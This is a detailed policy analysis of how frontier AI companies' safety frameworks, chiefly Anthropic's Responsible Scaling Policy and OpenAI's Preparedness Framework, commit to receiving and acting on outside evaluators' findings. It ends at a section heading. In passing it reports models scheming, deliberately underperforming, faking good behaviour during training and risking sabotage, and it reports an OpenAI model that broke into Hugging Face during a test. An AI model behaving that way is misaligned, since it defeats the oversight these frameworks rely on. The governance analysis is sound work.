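# What frontier AI companies commit to do with external evaluation findings

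## What a framework would have to say about an outside finding

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will judge and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that automate AI research. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous ability from causing harm, such as filters on a model's answers, monitoring of its users, and limits on access. Before releasing a model, the company tests it, compares the results with its thresholds, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and then decides whether to release it.

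The company's own staff take most of these steps. Many companies also let outsiders test a model or read the reasoning behind a release, and these outsiders sometimes disagree with the company's conclusions. A company can commit to letting outsiders in without committing to act on what they find.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk reports, proposed the idea of such a policy in 2023, and companies began publishing their own that September. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which sorts the policies' contents under nine headings. METR found material on "accountability" in all twelve, but that heading also covers internal oversight, so the count is weak evidence that the policies involve outsiders. The passage METR chose for the Korean company Naver, for example, describes an internal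 centre, a working group and the board.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies' shared promise on outside evaluation is part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris.

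Each signatory committed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, as METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories without a framework: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

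Two of the eight numbered paragraphs deal directly with outsiders. The quotations here are from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial archive copy. Under paragraph I, companies assess their models' risks and should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Possible sources of these evaluations include independent evaluators and the company's home government. Under paragraph VIII, companies will explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the models' risks, the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it.

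Both passages are weak. Under paragraph I, companies "should" "consider" outside results "as appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when a result deserves consideration at all. Paragraph VIII is firmer, since companies "will" explain any outside involvement, but "if at all" means that a company could comply by explaining that it involves nobody.

Elsewhere in the text, the signatories say they will have outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (external red-teaming) and will reward third parties who report problems. In paragraph VII, they also promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where the information would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. No paragraph obliges a company to reply to an evaluator or to record what it decided and why, though the transparency promise could be stretched to cover how companies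 handle outside findings.

The commitments are also voluntary, and the signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments and said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

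### Who the outsiders are

External evaluation is the testing of a model or its safeguards by an organisation outside the company. Some of these organisations are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both work with companies on testing. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), it published guidance in July 2026 that called third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute has collected further advice from the network's members. The French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources start by working out how an evaluation bears on a decision. The Canadian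 institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding sensitive details. This advice is for evaluators and places no duty on the companies that receive their results.

Independent research organisations do many of the other external evaluations. METR is known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks without help, and Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme, which means pursuing their own aims while appearing to cooperate. Private firms also evaluate models. Scale AI says it reached an agreement with the US government's institute to be the institute's first independent model evaluator, and Irregular, a security firm, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.

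Evaluators' independence is limited in ways that differ between organisations. METR takes no payment for its risk assessment work, but acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens for using them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the result. According to the same post, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help people who want to misuse the model. But an evaluator working under them cannot count on being able to publish a finding that the company ignores.

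### Testing a model, reviewing a report

An outside organisation can examine either the model or what the company has written about it. The results are quite different in kind, although they look alike in a press release.

In a test, the company gives the evaluator access to some version of the model, often before release, and the evaluator sets it tasks or tries to break its safeguards. The resulting finding is an observation about the model's behaviour, and what it shows depends largely on which version was tested. For GPT-5, OpenAI let organisations working on cybersecurity and biology try the model both with and without its safety mitigations. Testing without the mitigations shows what the model can do, while testing with them shows whether they hold. Several organisations also had access to the model's written reasoning, which they checked for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

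In an external review, an outside organisation assesses the company's own risk report, reasoning or methods, starting from documents. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, treats this as "confirmation" and divides it into three activities. Assessors may re-run the company's tests to check the results. They may ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, for instance whether questions about pathogens reveal an ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. Or they may follow the whole chain of reasoning from evidence to conclusion, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Forum acknowledges that this last activity is limited, because documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what the company actually runs, and because a reviewer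 who doesn't interact with the model is unlikely to discover a new way of attacking it.

METR has done several reviews for Anthropic. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the risk of a model acting on its own to undermine safety. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. It then reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

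METR's finding concerns an argument, so it could be right even if the models pose very little risk. A company can repair a filter after a successful attack and have someone try the attack again, but it can answer a failed argument only with better evidence, a weaker conclusion or a rebuttal. A framework that provides only for outside testing may therefore have no set process for handling a finding like METR's.

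### What a company can do with a finding

A finding is any result, disagreement or recommendation that an outside party gives the company. A disposition is the company's recorded decision, with reasons, to fix the problem, accept the risk, reject the finding or defer it.

In a hypothetical case, an outside tester reports that a model's biology filter fails when users write their requests in a rarely used language. The company decides to fix the filter before release because it is the main barrier between an untrained user and dangerous instructions, and records that reason. Two weeks later, the tester repeats the attack on the repaired version. The attack fails, and the company closes the record with the date and the test result. If the company had found that the model's answers in that language were too garbled to use, it could have accepted the risk and recorded that reason, along with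 a date for checking the next model.

OpenAI says that when it was preparing gpt-oss in 2025, it recorded which recommendations from outside assessors it adopted and gave reasons for those it did not. Anyone can download and modify gpt-oss, and OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its staff retrained the model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst case. Few outside bodies have the equipment to repeat such work, so OpenAI asked the assessors to review the methods and results instead. They sent structured recommendations over several weeks, and some of these changed the final procedure.

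OpenAI gives the decisions and the reasons for them, but less detail about how the fixes were checked. It describes a feedback loop in which it addressed gaps that the assessors had pointed out, but does not explain who judged each gap closed. This is also the company's own account of a single release. It shows that such a record is practicable, but not that anyone can rely on getting one.

### Five questions for every text

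The Frontier Model Forum lists four fundamentals of a good third-party assessment: methodological rigour, domain expertise, appropriate access and security readiness. All four concern the assessor and the conditions of the work. A commitment about findings also has to cover what happens after the assessment, and five questions show how far a given framework or law does so.

1. **Must the company obtain outside assessment, and on what trigger?** A trigger is the condition that brings the duty into force, such as a model reaching a capability threshold, a major release or a fixed interval. Where there is none, the company chooses when to invite scrutiny and may choose not to. Wording that leaves a duty to the company's own judgement, such as "may" or "where appropriate", is a discretionary clause. The "as appropriate" of the Seoul commitments is an early specimen.

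2. **Who receives the findings, and before or after the decision?** A tester may send results to a research team while an executive several levels up approves the release. Unless someone has the job of carrying the finding from one to the other, the executive may never see it. Timing matters as much. A finding that arrives after launch can still lead to a repair or a restriction, but it cannot affect the decision to launch, and with a downloadable model the company has no way to call back the copies.

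3. **Who weighs the findings, and what weight do they carry?** An outside objection could block a release, or oblige the company to rebut it before going ahead, or simply join a pile of other evidence. Companies tend to describe the last of these. In a report to the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, OpenAI wrote that results from outside testing inform its model review, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. A result can "inform" a decision that goes entirely against it. It also matters who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which an advocacy group grades the companies, judged that the updated frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

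4. **Must the company answer, and publicly?** A private reply at least tells the evaluator where the matter stands. A public one lets everybody else compare the objection with the response, and it can leave out the details that would help an attacker. Publishing the evaluator's report does not settle this, because a company can print a criticism in full and never respond to it.

5. **Does anyone follow each finding until the company has resolved it?** Deferral is a legitimate disposition, but without a date and a responsible person it is hard to tell from neglect. At present the evaluator sometimes does the following up. When Anthropic was due to revise its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) undertook to publish a further review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. That was METR's own undertaking, and it covered METR's opinion of the report. A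 duty on the company would name someone to track the finding and a test for closing it.

The most relevant frameworks come from seven companies covered by the Seoul commitments. They are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and other American state laws on audits are also relevant. In autumn 2026, companies added promises to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal systems, records and staff.

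## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Zinner (2026) still cited it as the company's policy on 12 November, in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

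Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in the policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, reasoning that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic (2026) listed more transparency and accountability in its decision-making among the aims of the rewrite. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy's formal provisions on external review all concern these reports.

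### From draft to approval

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The public models are already in use when the report appears. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the rules on external review do not apply to these analyses.

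Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft. They include the results of tests conducted "internally and by external parties as appropriate", which gives Anthropic discretion over external testing.

Anthropic "will" then seek comprehensive feedback on the draft from its staff, who look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and it "may" use that feedback to improve the report. It will "usually" also consult trusted outsiders with relevant expertise. These outsiders need not meet any test of independence, and Anthropic does not promise to publish their comments. This consultation is separate from the formal external review in section 3.6 of the policy.

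The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees and interprets the policy, approve the report. They receive it with the internal feedback and "any available external feedback", then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models. They do not have to wait for outside comments that have yet to arrive, or record what they thought of the ones they read.

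After approving the report, the two officers promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy does not require them to send the external feedback, though this could be a drafting slip. If an outside expert had warned that a test could not support the report's conclusion, the chief executive would see the warning, but the board and the Trust might not. They could still learn of it, since Anthropic briefs the Trust regularly and either officer could forward the comment.

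The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to dangers that other developers' models already create. The policy does not specify whether the board and the Trust receive the external feedback in that case either.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is separate from the board and elects a majority of the directors, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, a news summary of the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to the same summary, seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers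 the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The Trust gained its role in external reviews through version 3.2, in April 2026. According to Anthropic's summary of the changes, that version authorised the Trust to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, and formally required that the Trust be briefed regularly. Anthropic must carry out a review that the Trust requests. The review can cover a whole report or particular sections, and can be public or private. Anthropic also consults the board when it chooses reviewers, but needs only the Trust's approval.

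The Trust can unconditionally request a review of any Risk Report, however capable the models are and however little Anthropic has redacted. It seems not to have requested one so far. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and wrote that in its place he would at least request one next time.

The Trust's powers over reviews have two weaknesses. The policy does not specify who receives a private review, so it is unclear whether anyone beyond the Trust and the company's leaders would know the result. The powers also depend on a document that the board can amend after only consulting the Trust. The Trust elects most of the directors, which gives it some protection, but this protection works slowly.

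### When a review is compulsory

Under Section 3.6, Anthropic "will work toward a practice" of seeking comprehensive public reviews, in which one or more outside organisations receive a private version of the Risk Report and publish comments on it. However, unless the Trust requests a review, Anthropic must complete one only when a report both covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted".

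A model is highly capable if "we conclude" that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and development. The "we" is Anthropic, and section 3.6 names no particular person or body to make the judgement. The company can reach the conclusion in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which several conditions have to hold together:

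- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. It uses two baselines, the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Progress has to be double both.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
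- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress would be difficult. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, two normal years of progress fit into one, and the scale grows 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results.

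Under the policy, a report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide whether a report meets this definition, and the wording suggests that any one of them is enough. Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version hides too much.

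The redaction condition makes sense, because if Anthropic publishes nearly everything, any competent outsider can review the report without an invitation. The capability condition is harder to defend because it covers only one kind of danger. The policy has other thresholds, including one for models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. Even if a model crossed that threshold and Anthropic redacted most of the biology chapter for good security reasons, the policy would not require an external review.

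Both conditions still apply when a model reaches the automated research threshold. For such models, Anthropic promises Risk Reports "subject to external review by at least one" credible and disinterested party, without mentioning redactions. But this promise appears in a column of the policy that, according to a footnote, only summarizes commitments made elsewhere and adds nothing to them.

### The reviewers and their brief

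Reviewers need significant experience in evaluating dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI models. Anthropic particularly wants them to know how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model fakes good behaviour because it is being trained. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also must not have family or romantic ties to anyone at the company, or share a home with them.

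Anthropic adds that reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" makes this a weak test, since a firm could pass it by having just one client in another industry. The Trust's right to refuse a reviewer is probably the better safeguard.

Anthropic may redact the report it gives reviewers only where necessary to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because a passage is sensitive. Since version 3.4, it can divide a report among several reviewers, provided that at least one of them sees each section. This lets biologists review the sections on biology, but it also means that no one outside the company has to read the whole report.

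A review has to address four topics:

1. whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks;
2. how strong its reasoning and analysis are;
3. whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim, and why;
4. what else Anthropic could do to reduce the risks.

Reviewers also comment on the redactions, without revealing the redacted content. They describe the general nature and extent of the redactions, say whether they agree with Anthropic's stated reasons, and judge whether the company has struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and society's interest in transparency. They also say whether any redacted passage is material to a disagreement they have with the report, so the public knows when a reviewer has an objection whose grounds are redacted.

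Anthropic asks reviewers to put their findings in a written, public report. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, size or cost, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

The exception for confidential information can be very large in practice. In 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the result, and METR could disclose that it had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*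 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but commercial sensitivity would justify hiding a great deal of information that poses no danger.

### Why a review can arrive after the decision

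Anthropic commits to sharing the report with external reviewers within one week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. It then asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. Ordinarily, the board and the Trust receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

If a report has a coverage date of 15 February 2027, Anthropic has to publish it by 17 March, because the coverage date may be no more than 30 days old at publication. If the two officers approve the report on 1 March and send it to the board and the Trust the next day, Anthropic can wait until 9 March to send it to the reviewer, whose comments are then due on 8 April. Even if everyone met their deadlines, the review would appear three weeks after the report and more than five weeks after the approval.

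Anthropic can move faster and can give reviewers an early draft. It says it will try to work toward having the full review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later. That would help the directors, but the two officers could still decide before the review is complete.

Even an on-time review comes after the public models covered in a report have been released, and its usefulness depends on how quickly the models change. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It examines the August 2026 report and concerns the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days before the review was published. Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before publication. The review was part of METR's larger investigation, not a review required by section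 3.6, so Anthropic missed no deadline.

### No duty to answer

Anthropic does not promise anywhere in version 3.4, including the appendices and changelog, to reply to an external reviewer. It does not have to accept or reject a reviewer's recommendations, explain its choice, or correct a report that a reviewer has found inadequate. The closest wording is an expectation that Anthropic will "invest some time in answering follow-up questions" from reviewers. This helps reviewers understand the report while they are examining it, but does not cover the findings they deliver at the end.

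Anthropic's Risk Reports would be an obvious place to reply to external reviewers' findings, because each report must look back at the period since the last one. Anthropic must discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards, certain decisions to use new models internally, and any goals it missed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public plan for improving its safety measures. It does not have to discuss external findings. Adding that requirement would oblige the company to go through the previous reviewer's objections every three to six months.

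The policy sets out a process for staff who report that Anthropic may have broken it. The company must investigate promptly, take corrective action if the report proves right, and document the report and its findings. The board receives quarterly updates, including on reports that proved unfounded. The policy has no comparable process for an outside reviewer who believes that Anthropic's reasoning is unsound. An outsider might be able to report non-compliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has a general duty to deal with such reports, but an unconvincing argument about risk is not a breach of the policy.

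Anthropic commits to keep to its descriptions of safeguards in Risk Reports, including safeguards it plans to introduce shortly, or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. This commitment would cover a reviewer's recommendation if Anthropic adopted it and described it in a report, but a recommendation that Anthropic ignored would go unrecorded.

Anthropic writes that it wants reviewers' judgements to carry "significant weight in the eyes of the public as well as our employees". It does not specifically require the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board to give them any weight. A critical review would therefore influence the company mainly through embarrassment and pressure from staff. Both matter at a company whose employees chose it partly for its reputation on safety, but they depend on people reading the review and caring about it. Anthropic also cautions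 that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and that it is approaching the practice "as an experiment". That is a fair reason to keep the rules on method and timing loose, but it does little to justify the lack of a promise to reply. Replying would need no new institution and would show the company which parts of the experiment were working.

Anthropic does sometimes respond voluntarily. McCandlish published a response on the day METR's study appeared, although section 3.6 did not require him to. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside Anthropic and where the company stood in relation to its policy.

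### The yearly check on procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An assessor could check whether the Trust approved a reviewer, whether the reviewer received the report within a week, and whether 200 employees saw the unredacted version. The assessor would not judge whether the report's conclusions were right, or whether Anthropic was wise to disregard a reviewer who disagreed with them.

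Such checks can still find real lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reported on a review of its first year under the policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. The second lapse was a matter of substance as well as procedure, because a poorly conducted test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic conducted the review itself and judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk.

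In the yearly check, the assessor can only test whether Anthropic has kept its commitments. Anthropic has not promised to respond to external reviewers, so it could ignore all of their findings and still pass. The policy also does not require Anthropic to publish the assessor's report, and the independence criteria for external reviewers do not apply to the assessor.

### Outside input under version 2.2

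Before the rewrite, outsiders contributed at an earlier stage. In October 2024, Version 2.0 added input from outside experts to the company's assessments of capabilities and safeguards, and the two small updates that followed kept it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to consulting outside experts while it developed and carried out those assessments. The more important consultation, before the company made its final decisions, was optional.

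The old clauses did not provide for a published verdict or rules on conflicts of interest, as section 3.6 now does. A reviewer today has a better chance of being heard in public. But under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised not to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and outsiders helped with the assessments that informed that decision. If an expert had persuaded the company that a model had crossed a threshold, stronger requirements would have applied. Under version 3.4, a reviewer who shows that a risk is higher than Anthropic believed does not trigger any particular action.

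### Disputes over the trigger

Until 10 November 2026, Anthropic had not designated any model as crossing the automated research threshold, so the minimum commitment in section 3.6 had never applied. METR's work on the February and August reports went beyond what the policy required. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the policy also allowed the company to decline METR's involvement.

Critics have focused on whether Anthropic was right to say it had not crossed the threshold. In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of the August report to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, while the public version gave "less than a factor of 2". METR added that most of the relevant researchers, at both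 METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of METR's study and the policy, the company appeared to have crossed it already. Mowshowitz reproduces her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic made a further judgement on 9 November in the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times, with models of similar ability.

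These disagreements expose a problem with the trigger. METR's range for the acceleration was about 1.3 to 3, which includes the threshold of 2. Honest people can disagree about whether the same data make a review compulsory, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic, the company under review. Anthropic has a reason to put off concluding that the threshold has been met, because that conclusion also activates other commitments. For example, if it also believed it had a clear lead over its competitors, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

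Anthropic defends the high bar on the grounds that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. In version 3.4, it clarified that a steady pace of progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It argues that a steady trend may well continue without accelerating. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. An earlier threshold for external review would be an easy one to start with, since a review does not delay a release.

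On 10 November, the day after the Mythos 5.2 card was published, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold after all. In a passage Zinner quotes from the filing, the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had published its review five days earlier. The quoted passages do not mention METR, and without a record of how Anthropic responded to METR's finding, outsiders cannot tell whether it influenced the company.

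It is also unclear whether a review is now compulsory. An expected pace of progress can meet the threshold, but the requirement in section 3.6 depends on whether a particular model crosses it. Anthropic could treat its declaration as making a review compulsory for the next Risk Report, or it could say that the report covers only current models and that none of them is highly capable. Under the policy's timetable, that report is due between November 2026 and February 2027. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, under a pledge separate from version 3.4.

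## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI has two frontier safety frameworks. It uses the Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. It published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under both, OpenAI decides when to bring in outsiders.

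### Which version is in force

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two recent warnings. In July, one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the change more mildly, saying that OpenAI was looking to "evolve" the framework.

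OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes a statement from late September that OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", but the statement was about training and may refer to a different document. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, include no new framework. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, therefore appears to be still in force.

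Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers three "Tracked Categories" of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

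In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2 of the framework. OpenAI had apparently not published the expected update by then.

Version 2 also calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI has a better defence here, because it had paused internal work on Astra in August until the work met stricter security controls, and its September post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. Version 2 does not specify where OpenAI has to set out the standard, so a post may be enough. The missing update isn't strictly a broken promise either, because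 OpenAI wrote "expect" rather than "will". But it shows that OpenAI can fail to do what the framework says it expects to do, and the framework's clauses on outsiders contain a lot of similarly soft wording.

### From automated test to final decision

OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release, to some systems that only its staff use, and to major changes in how it offers an existing model. The evidence moves through five steps:

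1. OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", automated tests that serve as proxies for a dangerous ability. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. It puts the results in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to read them, and submits the report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company.
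3. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or recommend a "deep dive" to gather more evidence.
4. For a model that needs safeguards, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.
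5. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

Outside evaluators' clearest role is in the deep dives, which "may include" expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies and assessments by independent evaluators. Deep dives are meant to check whether the automated tests measure the right thing, but the advisory group decides whether to request one after reading the results of those same tests. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the group sees a reassuring score and has less reason to request the deep dive that would expose the mistake. OpenAI also says in the framework that it will do periodic deep dives, which would help, but it doesn't say how often.

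OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The company's own judgement can also be wrong. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the July incident because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. That decision was about monitoring and was not a formal ruling on a threshold, but OpenAI relies on similar judgements when it decides whether a model needs outside testing.

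Version 2 does not name a team to write the two reports or to pass outside results to the advisory group. In 2023, a Preparedness team was responsible for writing the reports, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

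The advisory group has limited power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group will "strive" to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership can reject them, or decide without the group's participation, because the group cannot "filibuster". A release could therefore go ahead on schedule even if an outside finding convinced every member of the group that it should be delayed.

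The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This is the strongest check in the framework, but the committee has no automatic right to see external evaluators' findings. It gets "visibility into processes" and would have to know about an objection before it could ask for details.

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group reviews every deployment that the framework covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a somewhat looser role for the group. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release, but the review's conclusions only "may be reviewed" with the group. The post also covers decisions during training, which could explain the weaker wording. If OpenAI uses the same wording in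 the rewritten framework, outside experts could lose their most direct route to the people who advise on a release.

### Three clauses on outsiders

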